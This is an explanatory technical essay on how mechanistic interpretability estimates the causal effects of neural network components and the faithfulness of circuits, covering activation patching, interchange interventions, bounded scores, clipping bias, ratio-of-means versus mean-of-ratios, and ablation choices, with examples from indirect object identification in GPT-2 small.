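# Estimating the causal effects of network components, and the faithfulness of simpler causal models, from sampled interventions

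## Component effects, simpler causal models and what is estimated

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Its main experimental method is the intervention, in which a researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites an internal value partway through, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and observes how the output changes. Researchers use these experiments to support claims that a particular part of the network contributes to a behaviour, or that a simpler object, such as a hand-written algorithm or a small fraction of the network, behaves as the whole network does. The evidence for both kinds of claim is normally an average. Researchers choose inputs and interventions, score each result, and report the mean score. They only began around 2025 to treat this mean openly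 as a statistical estimate that can differ from the true value.

### The network as a causal model

A neural network computes its output in stages. Each layer holds a list of numbers, its activations, which depend on the activations of the layer before. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small case with two hidden layers, which in slightly changed notation reads:

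H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), O = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the hidden activations, and O is the output. Together the equations form a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of its causes. Only X is set from outside the network. Nothing inside the network is random, so the value of X determines all the others.

Real networks have many more variables. Most networks studied in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their layers contain attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another, and blocks of neurons that process each position separately. Here, a component can be a neuron, a head, the whole output of a layer, a direction in the space of activations, or a connection between two parts. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann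 and colleagues, 2024) treats the network's full computation graph as its complete causal graph. That graph is correct by construction but far too large to read, so people look for something smaller.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations. To set a neuron in the second hidden layer to zero, the researcher replaces the part of f₂ that computes this neuron with 0. f₁ and f₃ stay the same, and the network computes its output from the new value. The replacement can also be a simpler function of the same inputs, or a value copied from a run on a different input (activation patching). In causal inference, do(H₂ = h) means that someone set H₂ to h rather than observing that value.

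The distinction matters because a network's activations correlate with many things. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property off a layer's activations. If it succeeds, the property is decodable there, but later layers may not use it. In the simplest case, a probe reads the property from a neuron that tracks it perfectly but whose outgoing weights are all zero, so changing the neuron never alters an output. Less obviously, the activations and the output may share a common cause. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer whose activations predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. An earlier layer may encode another concept that drives both the activations and the refusal, in which case editing the predictive layer could have no effect on the refusal.

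In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) compared probing and intervention on one network, a version of the language model BERT that they had trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Probes detected the relation between the sentences' object noun phrases at nearly every location tested, but interventions showed that this information affected the network's answer at only a few of those locations.

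Interventions on networks also avoid the fundamental problem of causal inference. A doctor who gives a patient drug A never learns what drug B would have done to the same patient at the same time, so clinical trials compare groups of patients instead. With a network, the experimenter can run the same input again under the other treatment, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

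### A running example: indirect object identification

Much of the work on these methods uses one task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent reader continues with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small performs this task. GPT-2 small is an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

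For every possible next word, the model produces a raw score, the logit, which it then converts into a probability. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is zero when the two names are equally probable and positive when "Mary", the correct name, is more probable. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The mean logit difference was 3.56, and at that value the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small rated the correct name as more probable than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but gave it an average probability of only 49%. The logit difference compares the two names with each other, regardless of how likely the model is to produce a name at all.

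To find out which parts of the model make that choice, researchers compare three runs, here in the form that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe:

1. The clean run uses the original sentence. The experimenter stores the activations.
2. The corrupted run uses a minimally changed sentence. For IOI, Zhang and Nanda replace the second "John" with "Mary", which gives "Mary gave a drink to" and makes "John" the right answer.
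3. The patched run uses the corrupted sentence again, but one component takes the activation it had in the clean run. Everything after it recomputes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run, and 0.5 when one head takes its clean value in the corrupted run. The patch has moved the logit difference by 4 of the 7 points between the two runs, and researchers often report this as a fraction, here 0.57. The two sentences differ in one word, so the effect concerns only that difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a component unaffected by the change will not show up, however important it is for processing the sentence as a whole.

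### Two kinds of claim

A component-effect claim is a claim about the network itself, that a particular head or set of heads causally supports the behaviour. Wang and colleagues made several for IOI. In their account, Name Mover Heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output, and S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers away from the name that occurs twice. Such effects depend on the experiment used to measure them. Zhang and Nanda patched each head in turn over 500 prompts, using the corruption above and the logit difference. With their threshold, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads but only one of the three Name Movers. A small average effect is therefore weak evidence that a head plays no part in the behaviour.

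The other kind of claim is that a simpler causal model works the same way as the network. For IOI, Wang and colleagues propose a three-step algorithm that finds all the names, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the remaining one. The simpler model can also be a pruned or compressed network. The claim requires the parts of the two models to correspond, so that changing a variable in the simpler model has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network. Agreement on ordinary inputs is too weak a test of this, since many different procedures give the right name.

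Geiger and colleagues explain the test with arithmetic. A network adds three digits x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the sum at some location L, and then adds z. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If the algorithm runs on the base input but its intermediate sum is set to the source value, 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The corresponding interchange intervention runs the network on (1, 2, 3) with the activations at L copied from its run on (4, 5, 6). If L holds x + y, the network should also output 12. If the network's and algorithm's outputs agree for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the location that holds z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

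One pair proves little, because different hypotheses can predict the same output. If L had held y + z instead, the patched network would still have computed 12, as 1 + 11. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the output would be 12 under the original hypothesis and 13 under this one.

A circuit, such as the one of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues describe, can be treated as a reduced model or as a set of components. It serves as a reduced model when a researcher disables everything outside it and compares its output with the full model's, and as a set of components when the researcher restores its heads in a corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour returns. Asiaee classifies such cases by the score reported.

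### The common form

For all their differences, researchers usually test both kinds of claim by estimating a quantity of the form

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where X is an input drawn from a stated population, I is an intervention drawn by a stated rule, Y is the score of the result, and E denotes the mean over all such draws. Asiaee proposes this as the general statement of what interventional experiments measure, with Y limited to the range from 0 to 1. The two running examples fit it as follows.

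| | A head's effect on IOI | The addition algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| X | A clean sentence and its corrupted partner | A base input |
| I | Restore the head's clean activation | Give the intermediate sum its value on a random source input |
| Y | Fraction of the logit difference recovered | 1 if the two outputs agree, otherwise 0 |
| θ | Mean recovery | Interchange intervention accuracy |

In the first column, *I* is fixed because the claim concerns one head, so only the sentences vary. To estimate the average effect of heads chosen at random, a researcher would vary *I* as well. The last entry in the second column is the standard measure for simpler causal models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines it as the proportion of examples on which the two outputs agree.

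Some measures and claims in the literature don't have this form. Vig and colleagues averaged a ratio with no upper limit. Geiger and colleagues reported the size of the largest subset of their examples within which every interchange succeeded, which is a stricter measure than a mean. A claim that a circuit never fails is about the worst case, and a mean gives almost no information about it.

### Estimand, estimator and estimate

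Statisticians distinguish three things that "the measured effect" can mean. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. The estimator is the procedure for approximating the estimand from data, and the estimate is the number the estimator produces.

The addition network takes three digits from 0 to 9, so it has 1,000 possible inputs and 1,000,000 ordered pairs of base and source. Suppose the network and the algorithm agree on 930,000 of these pairs. Then the estimand, θ, is 0.93. A researcher who cannot run every pair might draw 200 at random and use the share that agree as the estimator. If 182 agree, the estimate is 0.91. A colleague who repeats the procedure might find that 189 agree and report 0.945. The two estimates differ only because the samples differ. Neither researcher can tell from the estimate alone how far it is from θ, but a confidence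 interval can put limits on the error.

Two agreement rates can differ and both be correct, because they can measure different quantities. In 67,000 of the million pairs, the base and the source have the same x + y, so the interchange leaves the algorithm's output unchanged. Geiger and colleagues paid special attention to pairs where the intervention does change the output. If the addition network agrees with the algorithm on all 67,000 unchanged pairs, it agrees on 863,000 of the remaining 933,000, or 92.5%. The correct figure is therefore 0.93 for all pairs and 0.925 for pairs where the output changes. The gap between two estimands can be much wider. Joshi and colleagues observe that the accuracy of a probe and the effect of an intervention are also separate estimands, and no amount of data on the first turns it into an estimate of the second.

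### Where the uncertainty comes from

Running the experiment gives the exact effect of a fixed intervention on a fixed input, because the network is deterministic and the score comes from its logits. Uncertainty arises when someone generalises from the cases run to a population of cases. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) computed the exact effect of each connection between components in GPT-2 small, one input at a time, and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean.

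That spread comes from the network and the prompts, so better measurement would not remove it. A larger sample does reduce the error in the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independently drawn prompts give a standard error of about 5% of the mean. That is tolerable for a single strong connection, but less so for ranking thousands of connections, many of which have nearly equal effects.

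The other source is approximation. Computing exact effects takes separate runs for every component and input, so researchers working with larger models often estimate them from gradients, the derivatives of the score with respect to the activations. Méloux and colleagues found that the most common such method gave scores whose standard deviation often exceeded their mean, and that it also shifted the average scores. Using more prompts averages out the scatter but not the systematic shift, so the researcher ends up with a precise estimate of the approximation's mean instead of the effect's.

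### From mediation analysis to statistical estimation

During the 2010s, most work on the internals of language models relied on visualisation and probes. Mueller and colleagues date the first experiments in the current causal style to 2017 and 2018, and credit Vig and colleagues with popularising it in 2020. Vig and colleagues borrowed causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. For example, if a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, some of the drug's effect on health passes through the aspirin. In a network, the intermediate variable is a neuron or attention head.

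They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their language model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured a neuron's indirect effect by leaving "nurse" in the sentence, setting the neuron to the value it takes under "man", and recording the change in the ratio. They defined the effect as an expectation over a population of sentences, and used 2,873 sentences for the neuron effects. The effect therefore had the form θ from the start, but they did not account for sampling error.

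Interchange interventions came from a related line of work, which Geiger and colleagues developed in 2021 into a general method for testing whether an algorithm abstracts a network. The formal theory that followed, in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), leaves out probability because networks are deterministic. An exact match can be defined without probability, but an experimenter who has tested thousands of pairs out of many millions needs it to infer anything about the rest.

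Explicit statistical treatments appeared in 2025 and 2026. Méloux and colleagues treated the search for circuits as an estimation problem and measured its variance, and Asiaee derived error bounds for the common form. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan and Arbour (2026) derived the quantity that activation patching estimates and found that it combines a component's own effect with interaction terms, which depend on the state of other components. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) identified which of those interactions an experimenter can miss by patching one component at a time.

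## Turning the result of one intervention into a bounded score

Estimating θ = E[Y(X, I)] requires a single number, Y, from each run. A run of GPT-2 small produces about 50,000 logits, one for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, so the researcher must choose a formula to reduce them to one number. The formula determines which changes in the output count as an effect and whether the usual error bounds apply to the average.

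### The scores in use

| Score | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | logit(correct) − logit(wrong) | Unlimited |
| Probability difference | P(correct) − P(wrong) | −1 to 1 |
| Recovery fraction | (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) | Unlimited |
| 0–1 disagreement | 1 if two outputs differ, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 |
| KL divergence | Σ P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w)), summed over words w | 0 to infinity |
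| Circuit faithfulness | circuit's change / full model's change | Unlimited |

The logit difference suits tasks like IOI, which have one right and one wrong answer. But any plural verb can correctly follow "The books on the table". For such tasks, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses the total probability of the plural verbs minus that of the singular verbs. This score lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving gives a number between 0 and 1. But the score flattens out when the model is confident. With only two possible words, raising the logit difference from 5 to 10 increases the probability difference only from 0.987 to 0.9999.

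The recovery fraction was 0.57 in the IOI example, but it can also be negative, if the patch pushes the output further from the clean result, or above 1, if the patched run favours the right answer more strongly than the clean run did.

Both 0–1 disagreement and KL divergence compare the outputs of two models, such as a network and its pruned version, under matching interventions. 0–1 disagreement is already bounded, and one minus its mean is the interchange intervention accuracy. It ignores any change that doesn't alter the answer, such as a patch that cuts the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.1. KL divergence compares the full probability distributions P and Q, so it doesn't require a list of right and wrong words. It is infinite if Q gives zero probability to a word that has nonzero probability under P. In theory a language model never outputs an exact zero, but Wu and colleagues got infinite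 values with the small model Pythia-160M because the computer rounded tiny probabilities down to zero. A researcher can bound the score by choosing a ceiling c and reporting min(KL, c)/c, which gives every divergence above c the same score. Asiaee found that clipped KL and 0–1 disagreement gave similar results under mild interventions and different ones under severe interventions.

Circuit faithfulness measures recovery for a whole circuit. The researcher runs the clean input while holding everything outside the circuit at its corrupted activations, then subtracts the corrupted run's logit or probability difference from the result. Faithfulness is this change divided by the full model's change, which is computed the same way but with nothing held fixed. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full change.

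### Why the range has to be known

If scores can be arbitrarily large, no finite interval computed from a sample can be valid for the mean of every possible distribution, because prompts too rare to appear in the sample can still change the mean a lot. Suppose a score is 10 million on one prompt in a million and 0 on all the others. Its mean is 10, but a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of containing only zeros, and such a sample can't be distinguished from one drawn from a population where the score is always 0. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, a one-in-a-million prompt can change the mean by at most a millionth.

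Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest distribution-free bound, makes the role of the range explicit. For n independent scores between a and b, the sample mean differs from the true mean by at most

(b − a) √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 scores between 0 and 1, the 95% margin is 0.043. The values of a and b have to come from the definition of the score, since the smallest and largest values in the sample may miss the extremes, as they do in the example above.

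Asiaee suggests either clipping unbounded scores, such as raw logit differences, or making an assumption about their tails, for instance that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution. That assumption is hard to defend for a ratio whose denominator can come close to zero.

### What clipping does to the mean

Asiaee clips the recovery fraction by replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This changes the estimand as well as the range. Take a head whose raw recovery is +0.1 on half of all prompts and −0.1 on the other half. Its mean recovery is 0. After clipping, the scores are 0.1 and 0, and the mean is 0.05. For any raw recovery R,

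E[clip(R)] = E[R] + E[max(−R, 0)] − E[max(R − 1, 0)]

The second term cancels every negative effect, and the third removes every overshoot. A larger sample does not remove this bias, so a confidence interval entirely above zero is not evidence that the head helps on average. The bias also distorts rankings, because a head that recovers 0.04 on every prompt ranks below this one, whose positive and negative effects average to zero.

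A head with a recovery of −0.3 on every prompt gets a clipped score of 0, the same as a head that does nothing. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues described includes such harmful heads, called Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of the correct name. Clipping also hides scores above 1. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit by disabling individual connections outside it instead of whole heads, and its median score was well above 100%. Clipping would turn at least half of those scores into 1.

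Asiaee defends clipping by arguing that extreme values often come from interventions that push the network into states it would never normally reach. This is a reasonable argument for cutting off a recovery of 50 or −50, but it doesn't justify a cut at exactly zero, where the effects of most unimportant components lie. A wider range, such as −1 to 2, would keep small negative effects and moderate overshoots, but it would triple the Hoeffding margin, so the same precision would take nine times as many prompts.

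### Ratios with small denominators

Recovery and faithfulness both divide by the full model's change, which varies from prompt to prompt. One can compute a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios, or average the numerators and denominators first and then divide. The two can give very different answers, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | Full model's change | Circuit's change | Gap | Ratio |
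|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.60 | −0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.70 | −0.30 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 4.50 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.42 | +0.40 | 21.00 |
| Mean | 3.005 | 2.805 | −0.20 | 5.93 |

The mean of the ratios is 5.93, while the ratio of the means is 2.805/3.005, or 0.93. The circuit's error on prompt 4 is no larger than on prompt 1, but the denominator is 200 times smaller, which inflates the mean of the ratios. The ratio of the means avoids this because it weights each prompt's ratio by the size of the full model's change.

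Clipping the ratios lowers their mean to 0.925 and limits how much one prompt can change it. But when a prompt's denominator is tiny, the sign of a small error still determines whether its score is 0 or 1. If the gap on prompt 4 had been −0.40 instead of +0.40, its ratio would have been −19, its clipped score 0, and the clipped mean 0.675.

Both versions are in use. Wang and colleagues averaged before taking the ratio when they evaluated the IOI circuit. When Miller and colleagues took the ratio for each prompt instead, the circuit's score rose substantially, and a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Among recent papers on finding circuits, *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as a mean of ratios, while *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a ratio of means.

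The ratio of means divides one expectation by another, so a bound on a single mean E[Y] doesn't apply to it directly. But if the full model's mean change is positive, the ratio exceeds 0.9 exactly when the mean of (circuit's change − 0.9 × full model's change) is above zero. This is an ordinary mean, although with logit differences the quantity being averaged is still unbounded.

### When a terrible score does not mean a bad circuit

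Wu and colleagues tested whether extreme per-prompt scores arise because a circuit found by averaging over many prompts fits some of them badly. They found a separate circuit for each prompt and measured its unfaithfulness, U = |1 − faithfulness|, which is 0 for a perfect circuit. U still varied widely. In one set of subject–verb agreement prompts for GPT-2 small, with circuits of about 826 connections, most prompts had a low U but one reached about 20. For that prompt, a circuit of 31 connections had a U of 0.267, and some larger circuits reached about 80.

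Because U fluctuates this much, for each circuit size they also recorded the worst value of U at that size or any larger one. Prompts where the full model's change was small tended to have a high worst-case U. They then repeated the analysis without the denominator, using the absolute gap between the circuit's output and the full model's. The relation reversed, with smaller gaps tending to occur on prompts with a small change, so the huge values of U did not reflect huge errors.

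This does not explain why the gap fails to shrink in proportion to the full model's change, in which case U would stay constant. They attribute this to a pattern they call selective contribution scaling. Their method divides the full model's change among the network's connections. When the change is larger, the most important connections contribute much more, while the many minor ones contribute hardly any more. The minor connections therefore supply a larger share of the total on a prompt with a weak effect. A circuit of fixed size leaves most of them out, so it misses a larger fraction of the behaviour.

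Wu and colleagues tested each link in this chain with rank correlations, using two models, three tasks, and many sentence templates and circuit sizes. They expected a smaller change to go with contributions spread over more connections, a wider spread to go with a smaller share inside the circuit, and a smaller share to go with a higher U. Most of the significant correlations had the expected sign, but many correlations were not significant, which they attribute to templates where every prompt already has a low U. On one task, which asks for a year later than a given one, the absolute gap rose and then fell as the full model's change increased, and they left out the prompts with the largest changes when testing that relation.

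These results are a good reason to disregard a U of 20 on a prompt where the full model barely shows the behaviour. They are a weaker reason to treat variation between prompts as harmless, as Wu and colleagues largely do. They acknowledge that the circuit leaves out a larger share of the computation on weak prompts, which matters to anyone who wants to explain the model's borderline decisions. The spread also extends beyond outliers. Miller and colleagues found interquartile ranges of up to 50 percentage points for the IOI circuit, too wide to come from a handful of tiny denominators. They worry that such a circuit matches the model on average only because its overshoots and undershoots cancel.

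Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of means, partly because it is more lenient towards weak prompts, but it lets errors on different prompts cancel out. In the table above, it gives an unfaithfulness of 0.07. Dividing the mean absolute gap by the full model's mean change gives 0.13, because the error on prompt 4 no longer offsets the others. Reporting both numbers would show how much of a circuit's apparent accuracy comes from cancellation.

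### Combining scores across circuit sizes

Faithfulness also depends on how large a circuit is, since a circuit that includes the whole network has a faithfulness of 1. *MIB* therefore evaluates a method for finding circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, and plots faithfulness f against the proportion k. Two areas summarise the curve:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

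CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. *MIB* recommends CPR for finding components that improve performance, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including the parts that hurt performance. The two scores differ most when f exceeds 1. If f were 2 at every size, CPR would be 2, twice the value for a perfect match, but CMD would be 1, the same as if f were 0 at every size.

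Neither score has a fixed upper limit. Both also use a linear scale for circuit size, so circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections account for half of the result, and those with less than 1% account for less than a hundredth. Arora and colleagues point out that even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because f rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from 50% to 100% of the connections.

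In the original 2025 results, a gradient-based method called EAP-IG-inputs did best on average on both scores. Entries in a public competition later that year improved on those results, mostly by combining several methods or discarding connections with unstable effects. The competition report, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), gives EAP-IG-inputs a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for IOI on the model Gemma-2 2B. No single set of circuits can have both scores, because CMD is always at least the distance between CPR and 1. The scores must therefore come from different selections of connections, one that greatly exaggerates the behaviour and one that closely matches it.

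In September 2026, Arora and colleagues took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, learns a ranking of components by repeatedly picking a random circuit size and adjusting the ranking to increase the logit difference at that size. This objective rewards increases even after the logit difference exceeds the full model's. A month later, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared it with their own method on the public test set, using circuits made of whole components. Summed over 12 combinations of model and task, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for their method and 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution, out of a possible 12. Most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead on CPR came from overshoot, though its faithfulness also rose at smaller circuit sizes. The better method therefore depends on whether the circuit should produce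 the behaviour as strongly as possible or match the full model.

Both groups propose replacements that put circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so that small circuits count for more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues average faithfulness over prompts, cap the result at 1, and then average over sizes. Capping after averaging over prompts avoids the per-prompt bias of clipping but still gives an overshooting circuit the maximum score. Arora and colleagues replace the ratio with the share of prompts, at each size, on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one. This ignores the size of the margin, but each prompt contributes a 0 or a 1, so Hoeffding's bound applies at any given circuit size without clipping.

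## Choosing the inputs and interventions to average over

The mean θ = E[Y(X, I)] depends on the score and on how the researcher samples the inputs X and the interventions I. Two teams that use the same score on the same network but sample inputs or interventions differently can therefore get different results, however many runs they make, because they are estimating different means.

### Six choices in an ablation experiment

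In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed how much this matters for circuits. They described an ablation experiment in terms of six choices, listed here with the options Wang and colleagues used to test the IOI circuit. A node is a component, such as a head, and an edge is a connection from one component to another.

| Choice | Options | Test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons, sparse features | Heads |
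| Part replaced | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, value on another input, noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only some | Only some |
| Direction | Damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Set | The circuit or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. They then re-tested three published circuits. In the original test of the IOI circuit, it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the median score was above 100%. The score fell when they took replacement values from single prompts instead of averages, although for edges this difference was not statistically significant. It also fell when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations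 gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

The second circuit, from Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With every component set to its mean, the model was right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When the replacement values came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, neither the model nor the circuit was ever right, because those values carried information about the wrong athlete instead of just removing what distinguishes one athlete from another, as the mean did. The third circuit completes Python documentation in a four-layer model. In the edge-level test, it also did much better with means than with values from another prompt.

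### Prompts and their corrupted partners

The IOI circuit scored higher on sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than on those that begin "When Mary and John", even though "Mary" is the right answer in both. Its average score therefore depends on the proportion of each.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) found a larger effect of this kind in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and measured how its preference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. For each ordering of the symbols, they searched for the heads responsible. Ablating a single head removed 91% of the effect when the Bs came first, but ablating 12 heads removed only 66% when the Bs came last. They also chose eight heads using one ordering and patched them under another. Recovery scores ran from −0.84 to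 0.89, where 1 is exact recovery and a negative score is worse than no patch. A claim about which heads respond to the count is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ordering.

Different prompts can also lead to different circuits even when the mechanism is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in the prompt, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits they found for rare and common tokens had different edges, but each worked about as well on the other kind of token. Their search apparently returned different members of a family of equally good circuits.

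The corrupted prompt matters as much as the clean one. *MIB* points out that if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model chooses the indirect object over a random name, which is a different task from producing the indirect object. The benchmark supplies a fixed corrupted prompt for each clean one so that it evaluates all methods on the same task.

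### Replacement values

Zero is the simplest replacement, but it isn't inherently a neutral value for a network's activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore repeats its main experiments using means instead of zero. Gaussian noise, which researchers usually add to the input, can also push activations far outside their usual range. A mean, or the value from a similar prompt, tends to stay closer to that range and preserves what the prompts have in common.

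Miller and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiled program instead of training, so its workings are known. At each position it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that edge's value with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Setting the value to zero removes the position information, which puts the edge in the circuit, and each circuit is correct for its own ablation. Earlier researchers had graded three search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, even though the algorithms used values from other inputs, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit for the ablation the algorithms used, and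 made all three work on edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same reasoning applies to IOI. Zero ablation tests for the whole mechanism, including the part that determines that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that part in place, so it tests only for the part that chooses between the names.

The replacement value also sets the zero point of the faithfulness scale. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures faithfulness by comparing the circuit and the full model with a network in which every component is set to its mean value. A different replacement would change this baseline, just as it changed the accuracy of the fully ablated sports model from a third to zero.

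The choice of replacement value matters more in some cases than in others. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes circuits found using replacement values from corrupted prompts and then tested using means. On the Python documentation task, accuracy fell to 0.00 for circuits in two models, while a circuit in a third model still scored 0.92. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies heads that make a model add one too many after it has seen examples of such sums. Ablating these heads returned the model to ordinary addition on every test example, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value matched to the example. Such agreement makes a claim about a component much stronger because it no longer depends on one kind of replacement.

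An easier test can also lead to worse circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that it was easier for circuits to score well under activation patching than under mean ablation, but the circuits found with activation patching were less complete.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that an ablation should measure how well the network could perform without the component. Replacing the component's value deletes the information it conveyed about the input, and the harm from this loss is the effect the ablation should measure. The replacement can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers then treat the input as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

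In an invented example, a component's value a is 1 on half of all inputs and 3 on the other half, and the network outputs |a − 2|. The output is always 1, so switching between the two values has no effect on it. Replacing a with its mean, 2, changes the output to 0, and replacing it with zero changes the output to 2, so both ablations make the component look important. Replacing a with 1 or 3, the values it takes on real inputs, would leave every output unchanged.

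Optimal ablation uses the constant that keeps the outputs closest to the original ones:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X; a), M(X))]

M(X) is the network's normal output, M(X; a) is its output with the component set to a, and L measures the difference between them, for instance by KL divergence. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean, and use the remaining loss as the component's importance. No other replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the expected losses of individual constants, and none of those is below the loss at a*.

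On IOI in GPT-2 small, the loss for the median component when replaced by the constant a* was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss with values from random other prompts, and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. Like the mean, a* carries no information about the particular input, so Li and Janson attribute the excess loss under mean ablation entirely to spoofing. By that reasoning, at least two thirds of the median component's apparent importance under mean ablation came from giving later layers misleading values.

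Optimal ablation still depends on the prompts, since a* is tuned to them and can encode whatever they share. The loss on the prompts used for tuning will tend to be too low, so a researcher should also measure it on fresh prompts. The formula also allows a* to be a value that the component never takes.

### Direction, edges and positions

Noising corrupts a component in a clean run to test whether the behaviour needs it. Denoising restores a component in a corrupted run to test whether that is enough to bring the behaviour back. The two can give opposite results. If either of two heads can supply the right name on its own, corrupting one does nothing because the other still works, but restoring either one repairs a corrupted run. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either breaks the answer, and restoring only one does nothing.

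Li and colleagues therefore report removal and recovery separately. When the Bs came last, one method chose 12 heads that removed 70% of the effect and had a recovery score of 0.65. Another method's set removed 66% but scored 0.76, a trade-off that a single combined score would hide.

For a whole circuit, restoring is the more lenient test, because the clean outputs of the circuit's heads reach every later component, and those outside the circuit can help produce the answer. Corrupting every edge outside the circuit in a clean run prevents this.

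A similar leniency arises when researchers define a circuit by its edges but test it by its nodes. Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the selected edges with keeping every outgoing edge of the components where those edges start. The second test gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher. Miller and colleagues found the reverse for IOI, where edge-level tests gave higher scores than node-level tests. Both results are possible because the extra edges that a node-level test leaves in place can help or hurt the behaviour. Miller and colleagues consider this one of the few choices with a right answer. A circuit defined by edges needs an edge-level test, and one defined at particular token positions needs a test at those positions.

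### How many variables to change at once

Asiaee measured the effect of this choice on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has 512 units in its second hidden layer, and each simplified version keeps some of them. In each trial, Asiaee ran the full network and a simplified version on one image. Each retained unit had a probability p of taking its activation from a second image instead. The score was how closely the two models' outputs agreed. With 256 retained units, an average of about 26 activations are swapped at p = 0.1 and about 128 at p = 0.5.

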